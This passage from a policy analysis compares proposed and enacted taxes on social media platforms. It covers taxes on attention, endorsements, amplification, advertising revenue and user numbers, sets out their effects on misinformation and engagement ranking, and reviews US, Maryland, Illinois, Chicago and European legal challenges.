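The platform pays the total for all its users. Belgroun and colleagues suggest adding a similar charge for notifications above a set number. A company might then stop sending notifications to someone close to the time limit.

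Belgroun and colleagues list misinformation as only one of many harms. They mention it among the political harms, with Facebook's part in the 2017 genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar as an example. Most of the other harms they list, such as social inequality, could arise even if every post were true.

Suppose a tax charges platforms 1 cent for every ten minutes a user spends beyond two hours a day. A platform would pay 6 cents a day for someone who watches three hours of cookery videos, but nothing for someone who reads false posts about vaccines for half an hour and then decides not to vaccinate a child.

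The tax could still reduce misinformation indirectly. If it took all the revenue from a user's time above the threshold, the platform would have no reason to keep them scrolling with posts chosen for engagement. But this would affect only heavy users, and the platform might shorten their visits in a way that made the feed less trustworthy. The chronological feed in Meta's 2020 experiment had both effects.

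Time spent on an app is easier to measure than the truth of its content, but companies could still avoid the tax. If a company split one app into two and a user spent an hour and three-quarters on each, neither would reach a two-hour threshold. Belgroun and colleagues point out that even splitting an app might help, because switching apps gives people a natural moment to stop. They also consider limiting regulation to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union. That would spare small companies a heavy burden, but it would also exempt small apps that are highly manipulative.

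Belgroun and colleagues cite a precedent, the noise tax that airlines pay at some French airports to fund measures against noise. Uganda's 2018 social media tax is a warning, since it charged users instead of companies and was meant more to silence critics than to protect people. A tax that platforms pay is less likely to discourage people from speaking, unless the companies pass it on as a fee.

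### Comparing the three taxes

A tax that doesn't depend on whether a post is true can be higher for an accurate post than for a false one. In the example below, each post gets a million views and all the figures are invented. The example uses the version of the amplification tax that applies to every post.

| | False vaccine rumour | Accurate flood warning | Accurate science lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
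| Endorsements | 20,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Extra views from ranking | 600,000 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Hours of viewing above users' time limits | 3,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Tax of 1 cent per endorsement | $200 | $500 | $50 |
| Tax of $1 per thousand extra views | $600 | $800 | $200 |
| Tax of 5 cents per extra hour | $150 | $150 | $3,000 |

Raising the rates wouldn't help, because the platform would still pay 2.5 times as much for the flood warning as for the rumour under the tax on endorsements. A government could exempt emergency services, but it would then be judging sources, even if it didn't judge individual posts.

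The tax on endorsements is closest to the harm in political news, if people with extreme views do endorse more and the truth lies somewhere between the two sides. On vaccines, where the evidence strongly favours one side, a lower weight on endorsements could even make accurate posts less prominent. Solferino's tax on amplifying hateful posts targets its harm more precisely, but only because somebody has already identified the posts. A tax on all amplification is less precise, and a tax on attention is the least connected to falsehood.

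Platforms already count endorsements and time spent, so auditors could check either figure. If endorsements were taxed, auditors would also have to look for fake accounts, since a hostile group could use them to like thousands of posts and increase a platform's bill. The risk of a higher bill would at least give the platform a reason to remove such accounts. Amplification is much harder to check, because it is measured against a baseline feed that users never saw.

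A tax on attention would do the most damage to harmless content, because it would cover long lectures and conversations between friends as well as falsehoods. A tax on all endorsements would spare people who only read, but hotel reviews and practical advice would become less reliable if platforms responded by giving likes less weight. Limiting the tax to political posts would avoid most of that damage. If the rate also rose with the number of endorsements per user, a platform could respond gradually instead of ignoring the tax or removing its endorsement buttons. This combined design is the most promising of these options for political misinformation, although nobody has tested it on a real platform.

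## Taxing advertising revenue and user numbers

Legislators have mostly chosen to tax advertising revenue and user numbers, which companies already record, rather than endorsements or amplification. A tax office can check both figures without judging whether posts are true. But a platform could show far fewer false posts and still owe the same tax.

### Smaller platforms or less advertising

Romer would tax revenue from targeted ads, which software selects using data about each viewer. He would tax revenue instead of profit because a multinational company can use accounting to move profits to a low-tax country, whereas every ad has a viewer in a known place. *Romer's Progressive Tax on Digital Advertising* gives the example of a company that collects $100 million for ads shown to American users. If 7 per cent of those users live in New York, New York can tax $7 million of the revenue.

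Romer's tax rate rises with revenue. As Acemoglu and Johnson describe it, a company would pay nothing on its first $5 billion, and the rate on further revenue would rise in steps of $5 billion to $10 billion. On 2021 figures, Facebook and Google would have paid about 60 per cent on their last dollar of advertising revenue and 30 to 40 per cent on average. Romer, whose slogan is "If big is bad, tax big", wants smaller platforms because he thinks the largest have too much influence over public debate. He reported that Facebook took 59 per cent of American spending on digital political ads and Google another 18 per cent.

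Acemoglu and Johnson propose a flat 50 per cent tax on American digital advertising revenue above $500 million. They argue that if the government broke up Meta, the effects of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would be much the same unless the platforms also changed their business model. They therefore want less advertising altogether, and say that the purpose of the tax is not to raise money. Their threshold is low because small platforms can do the same damage as large ones, but they hope it is high enough to spare new entrants.

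Consider a platform with $10 billion a year in American advertising revenue, close to the estimate for TikTok that Acemoglu and Johnson cite. Under their tax, it would owe

50% × ($10 billion − $0.5 billion) = $4.75 billion

If a platform with $10 billion in revenue split into two equal companies, each would get its own $500 million allowance, and the combined bill would fall by only $250 million. Under Romer's tax, the platform would owe nothing on its first $5 billion. At a hypothetical rate of 20 per cent on the rest, it would owe $1 billion, while two companies with $5 billion each would owe nothing.

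### Bills and laws

Two bills in Congress resemble these proposals, while Illinois and Maryland have passed taxes with much lower rates.

| | Tax base | Threshold | Rate | Use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Real Life (IRL) Act | Advertising revenue of platforms with algorithmic feeds | $500 million | 10% to 50% | Parks, libraries, clubs and other meeting places | Introduced September 2026 |
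| Education Not Endless Scrolling Act | American digital advertising revenue | $2.5 billion | 50% | Tutoring, technical education, local journalism | Introduced December 2025 |
| Illinois platform fee | Illinois users each month | 100,000 users | 10 to 50 cents per user | State budget | Due to start January 2027 |
| Illinois advertising tax | Targeted ads seen in Illinois | $1 million a year | 10% | State budget | Due to start January 2027 |
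| Maryland advertising tax | Digital ads seen in Maryland | $100 million in worldwide revenue and $1 million from ads in Maryland | 2.5% to 10% | Public education | In force since 2022 |

MediaPost's *Bill Would Tax Platforms That Make Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) explains that a platform would owe the IRL Act's tax only if it used automated systems to promote content based on users' personal data. The 50 per cent rate applies to revenue above $10 billion, according to Senator Chris Murphy's office. The example platform would therefore pay at least $950 million and less than $4.75 billion, depending on the rates for revenue between $500 million and $10 billion. As under Romer's tax, a large company could lower its rate by breaking up. Three-quarters of the proceeds would go directly to local and tribal governments, which would compete with charities and membership organisations for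 the rest.

Under the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act, the same platform would owe $3.75 billion. The sponsor, Representative Jake Auchincloss, told *Time* that the tax was for the big social media corporations, "not the recipe blogs" (Alter, 2025, *Lawmakers Unveil New Bills to Curb Big Tech's Power and Profit*). But PolicyRisk's *Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* describes the tax as covering any company that hosts digital advertising and had at least $2.5 billion in American ad receipts the year before. On that description, Google would pay for ads beside its search results and Amazon for ads beside its products, although those ads have little to do with false posts in a feed.

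Senator Mark Kelly introduced another bill on the day Murphy announced his. It would tax digital advertising revenue, the use of AI and the "excess profits" of AI companies, and spend the money on job programmes and higher unemployment benefits. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reported that the bill had no co-sponsors and Kelly's office had not answered a question about how much the taxes would raise.

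The Illinois platform fee is the only one of these taxes that counts people instead of money. EY's *Illinois budget includes new social media and digital taxes* (2026) gives the monthly rates:

- 10 cents per user for a platform with between 100,000 and 500,000 Illinois users;
- $40,000 plus 25 cents for each user above 500,000;
- $165,000 plus 50 cents for each user above 1 million.

A platform with 8 million users in the state would owe $3.665 million a month, or about $44 million a year. Cortright reported that officials expect $200 million from the fee. At the top rate of $6 per user a year, raising that much would take about 33 million accounts in a state of fewer than 13 million people, so officials must be assuming that most residents use several large platforms.

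It is unclear which users and services the fee covers. A *Washington Post* editorial, quoted in Techdirt's *Illinois’ Social Media Tax Is A Modern Stamp Act* (2026), asks whether a traveller changing planes in Chicago is an "Illinois user", and whether a hiking app or a dating service is a social media platform. EY says legislators may settle such details before the fee starts. They may also abolish it. *Illinois sued over digital tax, fee* (Talamonti, 2026) describes bills filed in August to repeal both Illinois taxes, and two lawsuits that NetChoice, a trade group representing Meta, Google, X and TikTok, brought in September.

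Maryland's tax, which has the longest record of the state taxes, raised $170 million in its first two years, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group that opposes such taxes. Pennsylvania's House has advanced a similar bill, amended to spend the money on property tax relief for older people. The bill had 49 co-sponsors, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats. KSL's *Utah targets social media companies with new tax* describes a proposal to apply Utah's 4.7 per cent sales tax to targeted advertising and spend the proceeds on young people's health.

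The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 796 (Lowenthal)* (2025) is the clearest official statement that advertising encourages harmful design. It argues that the profits from digital advertising gave platforms powerful incentives to build features that exploit human psychology, though its main concern is teenagers' mental health. The bill proposed a tax for 2026 to 2031 but left the rate blank, and CalMatters' *AB 796* records a committee hearing in January 2026. The sponsors of these measures talk about children, loneliness, schools and jobs more than misinformation, and none of the rates is based on an estimate of its cost.

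### The incentive to rank by engagement

Popa-Wyatt objects to taxing revenue because harmful amplification could grow without increasing the tax. It could also fall without reducing the tax. If the $10 billion platform halved views of false posts and kept all its advertisers, it would still owe $4.75 billion under Acemoglu and Johnson's tax. Popa-Wyatt's levy avoids this problem by tying the rate on revenue to the HCER, but someone would have to measure harmful content.

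Supporters of a revenue tax can reply that it makes engagement itself less valuable. If the government takes half of every extra dollar of advertising, a platform has less to gain from keeping people scrolling. How much this changes the feed depends on what the extra engagement costs to produce. Let x be how strongly the ranking favours engagement, R(x) the advertising revenue this brings in, C(x) its cost to the platform and t the tax rate. Above the tax threshold, the platform will increase x until

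(1 − t) · R′(x) = C′(x)

If strengthening the ranking costs nothing, C′(x) is zero and the tax rate drops out of the equation. The platform then chooses the same x with a 50 per cent tax as with no tax.

Suppose a more engaging ranking would bring in an extra $2 billion in advertising revenue. With a 50 per cent tax on that revenue, the platform keeps $1 billion. If the ranking costs $200 million in engineers and computing, the platform will adopt it with or without the tax. The tax changes the decision only if the cost is between $1 billion and $2 billion. Changing ranking weights usually costs very little, as X's frequent adjustments suggest, so the tax should have more effect on expensive ways of holding attention, such as paying popular video makers to post more often.

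For the same reason, a revenue tax alone won't make a platform replace a profitable false post. If the post earns $5 more per thousand views than an honest one, it still earns $2.50 more after a 50 per cent tax. But the tax reduces the penalty needed to remove that advantage. A separate charge of $3 per thousand views of false posts would be enough alongside the tax, but without the tax it would have to exceed $5.

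A revenue tax could increase misinformation by making moderation less profitable. Suppose a platform spends $100 million on moderators, and this keeps $150 million of revenue from advertisers that would otherwise leave. Without a tax, the platform gains $50 million. With a 50 per cent tax, it keeps $75 million of the revenue but still pays the moderators $100 million, so it would save $25 million by dismissing them. A tax on profit would avoid this, because the platform could deduct the moderators' wages. But it would bring back the problem of platforms moving their profits abroad.

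The Illinois platform fee does even less to discourage engagement, because a platform owes the same for someone who visits for a minute as for someone who scrolls all day. The fee might lead a platform to drop users who bring in less than 50 cents a month, but few large platforms would have much reason to. EconoTimes reported that Meta earned $63.06 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly $6 a month for each of the 3.60 billion people who used its apps daily in June.

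### Moving to subscriptions

A tax on advertising influences a platform more when the platform has another way to earn money. Neither Romer's tax nor Acemoglu and Johnson's applies to subscription revenue, and all three hope that companies will avoid the tax by charging for subscriptions. Acemoglu and Johnson describe YouTube's subscription efforts as halfhearted.

Suppose the $10 billion platform has 100 million American users and earns $100 a year from the ads that each one sees. Without a tax, it loses $40 a year when a user switches to an ad-free subscription at $60. With a 50 per cent tax on ad revenue, it keeps only $50 from the ads, so it gains $10 from the switch. The tax therefore lowers the break-even price of a subscription from $100 to $50.

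Giving up all advertising would be much harder. The platform keeps $5.25 billion after paying Acemoglu and Johnson's tax, and it would need 87.5 million subscribers at $60 to match that. Most people are used to paying nothing, so the platform would more likely offer subscriptions and keep showing ads to everyone who didn't buy one. Those users would still have a feed designed to sell advertising.

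Subscribers would not necessarily get a more truthful feed either. Acemoglu and Johnson expect subscription revenue to depend on the lasting quality of a service. An extra hour of a subscriber's time earns the platform nothing directly, which removes one reason to favour provocative posts. But people who spend more time on an app are probably less likely to cancel, so the company might still rank posts by engagement to keep them. No government has tried Romer's progressive tax, so nobody knows how many companies would split up or change how they earn money.

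### Who bears the cost

A company that owes a tax can try to recover the money from its customers. ITEP, a tax research group, expects advertisers, platforms and users to share the cost of taxes on digital advertising. Opponents of California's AB 796 told lawmakers that the bill would raise costs for advertisers and consumers, according to the Washington Examiner's *California Democrat pushes to tax social media*.

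A platform that auctions its ads cannot pass on a tax simply by setting a higher price. An advertiser willing to pay $10 to reach a thousand people does not become willing to pay more because the platform is taxed at 10 per cent. The platform could show fewer ads, so that advertisers had to bid more for the remaining slots, or add a surcharge to the winning bid. Advertisers could offset a surcharge by bidding less. Yet *Romer's Progressive Tax on Digital Advertising* notes that companies have largely passed on existing digital services taxes, which apply to the revenue they earn from users in a particular country.

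If platforms pass the tax on to advertisers, that weakens the argument that it discourages engagement ranking. If advertisers pay all of it, the platform keeps as much from each ad as before and has the same reason to keep people scrolling. It loses money only if advertisers buy fewer ads. Fewer ads might satisfy Acemoglu and Johnson, who compare much advertising to an arms race in which companies spend money to drown each other out. Romer isn't especially worried about companies passing on his tax, because his main aim is to make advertising less attractive than subscriptions.

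Experience with small taxes may also be a poor guide to large ones. For the platform to keep $10 from an ad after a 50 per cent tax, the advertiser would have to pay $20. Many advertisers would probably cancel the ad or move to television, a newspaper or another untaxed outlet, so the platform might bear much of the tax itself.

Illinois forbids platforms to pass its fee on to users. Users can sue a platform that does so, and the platform cannot force them into arbitration (Staats 2026, *3 New Taxes for the Digital Age*). The ban would be hard to enforce against a platform that raised the price of an existing subscription and gave another reason. A court may also strike it down, as one did with a similar ban in Maryland, according to the law firm Kilpatrick.

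### Switching off the algorithm

The IRL Act gives platforms a more direct reason to change their feeds than an ordinary revenue tax does. Murphy's office says a company could avoid the tax by turning off its algorithm and showing posts in chronological order. Facebook used to have such a feed, and Meta has agreed, in a settlement with American states, to offer one to teenagers.

A company would compare the tax with the advertising revenue it would lose by switching. The table gives the least the Act could charge, assuming a rate of 10 per cent on all revenue between $500 million and $10 billion.

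| American advertising revenue | Minimum tax | Tax as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | 5% |
| $10 billion | $950 million | 9.5% |
| $50 billion | $20.95 billion | 42% |

If a chronological feed reduced advertising revenue by 20 per cent, the $50 billion company would gain by adopting it. The $1 billion company would keep its algorithm and pay the tax, unless its actual rate was much higher than 10 per cent. The incentive to switch is therefore strongest for the companies with the largest audiences.

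The exemption rewards platforms for removing personalised ranking, whether or not the new feed contains less misinformation. People might see fewer false posts in total on a chronological feed because they spend less time on it, but its posts could still be less reliable on average, as they were in Meta's 2020 experiment.

The exemption is also all or nothing. In Li and Gao's simulations, requiring a minimum level of predicted replies and quotes moved exposure away from low-credibility posts. If X adopted this requirement, it would still owe the full tax because it would still use personal data to rank posts. A platform might escape the tax by showing everyone the same list of the most-liked posts, which requires no data about the viewer. Such a list could still move political news away from the truth, as it does in Germano and colleagues' basic model. Congress could prevent this by limiting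 the exemption to feeds that ignore engagement. It could also lower the rate for platforms that reduced measured exposure to false content, but then auditors would have to judge whether posts were false.

### The effect on news publishers

News publishers also sell digital advertising, so a broad tax could harm organisations that correct falsehoods. Acemoglu and Johnson would accept that risk because they also want to discourage news outlets such as the *New York Times* from manipulating readers. An outlet would owe nothing until its digital advertising revenue passed $500 million.

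Legislators have been more protective of publishers. The IRL Act exempts newspapers, television and websites that are not algorithmic social media. Illinois exempts advertising on sites owned by news organisations or run on their behalf. The user-based tax in a Minnesota Senate (2025) bill threatens publishers more, because it depends on how many people's data a company collects. Alpha News reported a warning from the Minnesota Broadcasters Association that local stations might exceed the bill's 100,000-user threshold through website visits and newsletter sign-ups. A precise definition of a social media platform would solve most of this problem.

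Some bills would also give news organisations part of the proceeds. In *Congressman Auchincloss introduces the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act* (2025), the Office of Congressman Jake Auchincloss blames large technology companies for taking advertising from local journalism and cites research that 40 per cent of local American newspapers have vanished. A third of the revenue would fund credits for outlets that hire local journalists and for small businesses that advertise with them. California considered a similar bill in 2024, but it did not become law. *California SB 1327 Tax on Digital Advertising Revenue to Fund Journalism* (2024), from the technology trade group CCIA, describes a charge on companies with more than $2.5 billion in relevant receipts in the state. The charge would have excluded news media and funded journalism.

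Publishers might gain readers as well as money if the IRL Act led platforms to switch off their algorithms. In Gauthier and colleagues' study of X, news organisations' share of posts was more than twice as high in the chronological feed as in the ranked one. At those shares, users would see more news posts after the switch unless the total number of posts they saw fell by more than about 58 per cent.

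## Free speech, legal limits and trade retaliation

A tax on views of false posts requires someone to judge which posts are false, and critics regard that judgement as the beginning of censorship. Advocates answer that charging a company for a post's reach is different from restricting what its author may say. A tax on advertising revenue or user numbers does not require anyone to judge what people write.

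### Reach and speech

Kazemi and Mihalcea agree that fighting misinformation should not turn into censorship. Under their tax, the government would not remove posts or punish users. It would bill the platform, which would choose how to respond. Users could still publish posts that the platform demotes, and nobody has an obvious right to have software recommend their posts to a million strangers. Platforms already choose which posts to recommend, and they do so to make money.

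Critics reply that a charge can suppress speech too. If a government charged newspapers $1 for every copy that criticised a minister, the criticism would remain legal, but editors would print less of it. A charge of $2 per thousand views is far smaller but works the same way, since it reduces misinformation only if the platform shows people less of it. Advocates therefore can't say that the tax leaves speech alone, though they can rightly say that shrinking a post's audience interferes with speech less than deleting the post.

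A tax is worse than a ban in one respect, because the author may never find out that it has reduced a post's reach. A person whose post the government bans knows about the ban and can challenge it in court. Under a tax, the author notices only that fewer people are reading, and the platform, which pays the tax, has little reason to pay lawyers to defend one user's post.

The categories can also be wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped in May because investigators were taking the possibility of a laboratory leak more seriously. A tax that followed the February list would have charged platforms for carrying one side of an open question. Facebook made an honest mistake, but a government could misclassify claims on purpose. Independent auditors would make this harder, although the legislature that created them could replace them.

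### Taxes on the press in the Supreme Court

In 1934 Louisiana, then controlled by Senator Huey Long, put a 2 per cent tax on the advertising receipts of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Its sponsor called it a tax on lies, which a circular to state legislators put at two cents each. Thirteen papers had to pay, and twelve of them opposed Long. The US Supreme Court unanimously struck down the tax in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936) as a device to limit the circulation of information.

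*Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) went further, because nobody accused Minnesota of trying to silence anyone. The state taxed the paper and ink that publishers used beyond the first $100,000 worth each year, and one company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court objected to a special tax on the press and to an exemption that left only a few large papers paying it. In a passage that Techdirt quotes, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the threat of such taxes can work "as effectively as a censor". A legislature can raise a tax on a few publishers with little political risk, unlike a general sales tax, which every shopper pays.

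Arkansas exempted newspapers and religious, professional, trade and sports magazines from its sales tax but taxed a general-interest monthly. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled against the state because officials had to read a magazine to decide whether to tax it.

These cases concerned publishers who chose their own articles. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) extended some of the same protection to feeds. Florida and Texas had restricted large platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. The majority did not decide whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do, without any standards about content. A feed ranked purely by engagement would fit that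 description. Real feeds combine engagement ranking with content standards. X, for example, ranks posts by predicted reactions and then removes some of them in visibility checks.

### Applying the cases to each tax base

A tax on views of false posts is the hardest to defend in court, because officials or their auditors would have to read each post to calculate the tax, as in Arkansas. The First Amendment has no general exception for false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won a military medal. A government can restrict speech because of its content only if it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to achieve its aim.

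Preventing an epidemic is surely a compelling reason for the tax, but showing that the tax would help prevent one is harder. In 2011 the US Supreme Court rejected the studies California used to defend its ban on selling violent video games to children, because they showed that the games were correlated with aggression, not that they caused it. The evidence that false posts change behaviour has a similar weakness, and the experiments that come closest to testing cause found small effects or none. Labelling errors would add to the difficulty. In the earlier example, 38 per cent of the tax fell on honest posts because reviewers mislabelled one in a thousand of them.

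The government would have a much better case if it taxed only false commercial advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect. The proposals by Van Alstyne and by Parker and colleagues to penalise dishonest advertisers are therefore easier to defend than a tax on users' posts, as long as they leave out political advertisements.

A tax on every like and share would require no judgement about truth or topic, but it would still single out one kind of publisher. A federal appeals court also held in 2013 that liking a candidate's Facebook page is protected speech. Platforms could argue, citing *Moody*, that the weight they give to a like is an editorial choice. The government could reply that a platform that promotes whatever people like has made no editorial choice, and it is unclear which argument would win.

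The version of this tax that best fits the problem is also the most open to legal challenge. Germano and colleagues would tax endorsements of political posts and exempt hotel reviews. This would sort posts by subject, as Arkansas's tax did with magazines, and political speech gets the strongest protection.

Taxes on advertising revenue resemble Louisiana's tax, especially if they apply only above a high threshold. The main precedent in their favour is *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), in which the Court allowed Arkansas to apply its general sales tax to cable television while exempting newspapers. The Court saw little danger that the tax would suppress particular ideas, because it was general and covered about a hundred cable operators with varied programmes. A special tax on five or six social media companies would be harder to defend.

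User numbers are the modern equivalent of newspaper circulation. NetChoice, the trade group suing over these taxes, calls Minnesota's tax an "audience-based media tax" and compares its $100,000 allowance to a threshold of 100,000 users. The comparison is loose because Minnesota's tax was based on paper and ink rather than readership. Louisiana's limit of 20,000 copies is closer to a user threshold.

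| Tax base | What officials must judge | Closest precedent | A safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of false posts | Whether each post is true | *Arkansas Writers' Project* | Tax only false commercial advertising |
| Endorsements of political posts | The subject of each post | *Arkansas Writers' Project* | Tax all endorsements |
| Large platforms' advertising revenue | Nothing about posts, unless news is exempt | *Grosjean* | Tax all advertising, in any medium |
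| Social media users | Nothing about posts, unless news is exempt | *Grosjean* and *Minneapolis Star* | Tax every business that holds data on many consumers |

Each change in the last column makes the tax more general and so less targeted at misinformation in feeds. A corrective tax has to distinguish harmful from harmless speech, and American courts are most suspicious of taxes that draw that distinction.

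The reasons officials give for a tax can add to the legal risk. Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois defended the state's user fee as a way of "protecting our kids". According to Techdirt, the First Amendment lawyer Ari Cohn sees this as an admission that the state wants to punish companies for editorial decisions. But a corrective tax can't be justified without saying what harm it corrects. A legislature that says it only wants revenue may be safer in court, though it then can't explain why social media companies in particular should pay.

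### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Congress made permanent in 2016, also forbids states and cities to impose discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is discriminatory if the state does not generally impose it on similar goods, services or information that people get by other means.

The Act's definition of electronic commerce, quoted in the Maryland Tax Court's *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026), includes the delivery of information over the internet "whether or not for consideration", so a free feed probably counts. Platforms could argue that a state tax on false posts but not false newspaper articles discriminates against the internet. If the state extended the tax to newspapers, it would be taxing the press for falsehoods, as Long boasted of doing. A state tax on false posts might also conflict with Section 230, which overrides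 state laws that hold platforms liable for what users write.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act and the constitutional limits on state taxes that burden interstate commerce would not stop Congress from passing its own tax. The bills by Senator Murphy and Representative Auchincloss would have to satisfy the First Amendment, but they avoid the legal challenges on which Maryland has fared worst so far.

### Maryland's advertising tax

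Maryland passed its tax on digital advertising in 2021. A state court declared the whole tax unlawful in October 2022, but a higher court overturned that ruling on procedural grounds. The federal Tax Injunction Act generally keeps federal courts from blocking state taxes, so companies had to pay and then ask the state for refunds. TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Ad Tax on Constitutional and ITFA Grounds* (2026) recounts the litigation.

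On 14 August 2026 the Maryland Tax Court, an administrative agency despite its name, ordered refunds for Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock. The fullest of its three decisions is *Peacock TV, LLC v. Comptroller of Maryland* (2026). The main issue under the Internet Tax Freedom Act was whether digital advertising is "similar" to billboards, print advertising and broadcast commercials, which Maryland does not tax statewide.

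Each side called a marketing professor. Robert Palmatier, for Peacock, testified that a horse and cart, a Tesla and a rocket ship are similar because they are all forms of transport. Kenneth Wilbur, for the state, would not agree that a horse is similar to a race car, and argued that digital advertising is different because software automates and adjusts it. The Maryland Tax Court conceded that the question might be close in the abstract, but decided that purpose matters most and that all advertising tries to get people to do something, usually to buy.

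It also found that the tax unfairly burdened interstate commerce, because the rate depended on a company's worldwide revenue. Two companies that each earned $10 million from ads in Maryland could owe $250,000 and $1 million, solely because one company did more business elsewhere. Romer's progressive tax would have the same problem if a state based the rate on national or global revenue.

Only Peacock won on free speech grounds, and it won because of Maryland's news exemption. The exemption covered broadcasters and organisations "primarily" engaged in news, but not sites that mostly republish other people's material. The Tax Court compared it to the exemptions in *Arkansas Writers' Project* and found its terms too vague. The news exemptions in the Illinois advertising tax and the IRL Act could face the same objection, which should worry legislators who want to protect journalism.

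This part of the decision is less convincing than the rest. Maryland relied on *Leathers*, and the Tax Court barely explained how an exemption for news organisations threatened any particular idea. The Tax Court also suggested that a court could remove the exemption and keep the tax, since the legislature had originally passed the law without one. News publishers would then have to pay. The Tax Court thought an exemption for non-profit organisations might be lawful, but this would not help commercial newspapers.

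The Tax Court indicated that Maryland might have won on the other issues if it had taxed all advertising at one rate, whatever the medium or the size of the company. Such a tax would do almost nothing to discourage engagement ranking in particular. MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026) reports that the state appealed in September, so these rulings may not last.

### The ban on itemising the tax

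Maryland had also barred companies from passing the tax on to advertisers through "a separate fee, surcharge, or line-item". A company could raise its prices to cover the tax but could not show the tax on the bill. The state defended the ban as a rule about commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech.

In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit rejected that defence. Accounting Today's *Court strikes down ban on disclosing Maryland digital ad tax* quotes Judge Julius Richardson, who wrote that "complaining about taxes remains a grand American political tradition." A lower court then barred the state from enforcing the ban. The appeals court's ruling left the tax itself in place. PwC's *Fourth Circuit finds Maryland’s pass‑through prohibition in digital advertising tax unconstitutional* (2025) explains that the judges decided only how companies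 may communicate the tax's cost.

Illinois's ban on passing its fee on to users covers price rises as well as added charges, according to Beecher Local's *‘Half-baked’ Illinois social media tax poised to tee up court challenges* (2026). The Fourth Circuit's reasoning may not apply to this ban, because Illinois restricts the price rise itself, while Maryland restricted what a company could say about it.

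### Illinois and Chicago

NetChoice filed two lawsuits against Illinois in Cook County on 11 September 2026, one challenging the user fee and the other the advertising tax. Both rely on the First Amendment and the Internet Tax Freedom Act, according to *Illinois 'social media tax' unconstitutional, illegal, lawsuit says* (Bilyk, 2026). Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation told Talamonti that the vague definitions of a user and of presence in the state also raise problems under the Constitution's commerce and due process clauses.

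Illinois calls its charge on users a fee, but NetChoice's Paul Taske says legislators designed and debated it as a tax. The distinction could matter under the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which allows governments to charge for a specific benefit or service they provide, but Illinois plans to spend much of the money on its general budget. Renaming the charge would do little to answer the First Amendment claim.

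The advertising tax covers targeted ads served through a "digital interface or any other method of delivery", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Sues To Strike Down Illinois Taxes On Targeted Ads, Social Platforms* (2026). This wording seems carefully drafted and may help the state argue that the tax does not discriminate against the internet. But the tax applies only to ads that software buys and places using personal information, and few of those appear in print. The state also faces an unfavourable precedent from its own Supreme Court, which in 2013 struck down a tax rule for online marketing that did not apply to similar print and broadcast marketing. The Maryland Tax Court relied partly on that case.

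Since January 2026, Chicago has charged platforms 50 cents a month for each user above 100,000. Once the state fee starts, a large platform could owe both governments for the same user, which Taske argues raises a separate problem of double taxation. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in March, also claims that the Illinois constitution gives the city no power to impose such a tax. TaxProf Blog's *First Legal Challenge to Chicago’s Social Media Tax* (2026) reports that the complaint objects to exemptions for news, education and public safety websites.

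Chicago may benefit from calling its charge an amusement tax. An Illinois appeals court upheld the city's amusement tax on streaming services in 2019 because the city already taxed similar entertainment offline. NetChoice says social media should instead be compared with social clubs, community centres and professional societies, which do not pay the tax. The outcome will probably depend on whether the judge sees a feed as entertainment or as a meeting place.

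In Beecher Local's *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan* (2026), a city lawyer said that nothing had happened yet in the case, and officials said they were not counting the revenue towards the budget while it continued. That is sensible, given what Maryland may have to repay. However, Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Files First Case Over Chicago’s Social Media Tax* describes NetChoice's record against state and local rules for online content as mixed.

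### Britain and the European Union

European law protects false statements too, but less strongly. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU country, lets governments restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary for an aim such as protecting health. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2005 that people may spread information even if they strongly suspect it is untrue. A government would therefore have to show that its tax was proportionate to the harm, and it could reasonably point out that a tax is milder than a ban.

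British courts can declare that an Act of Parliament breaches the Convention, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. The obstacle in Britain has been political. In 2022 the government amended its Online Safety Bill to remove duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults, after complaints that they threatened free speech. The final Act makes it a crime to knowingly send a false message intending to cause real psychological or physical harm. Someone who shares a vaccine rumour they believe does not commit this offence, so taxing platforms for spreading it would revive the dispute over legal speech that the government had tried to end.

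The EU already regulates some of the same harms without a tax. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess whether their services, including their recommender systems, create risks to elections, public debate or public health. They must also reduce those risks, pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data and offer a feed that does not use profiling. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

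These duties could supply much of the information an exposure tax needs, though access to data has been difficult in practice. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Opponents of a national levy on misinformation might also argue that the Digital Services Act leaves no room for extra national rules on the same risks. Calling the measure a tax might help, since taxation remains mostly a national power, but an EU-wide tax would need every member state's agreement.

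The EU charges large platforms a fee to cover the cost of supervising them, in proportion to their monthly users and up to 0.05 per cent of worldwide profit. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions against them because the Commission had used the wrong procedure to set its method for counting users. The court kept the fees in place while the Commission corrected this. The ruling did not depend on whether a charge based on a platform's audience threatens free speech.

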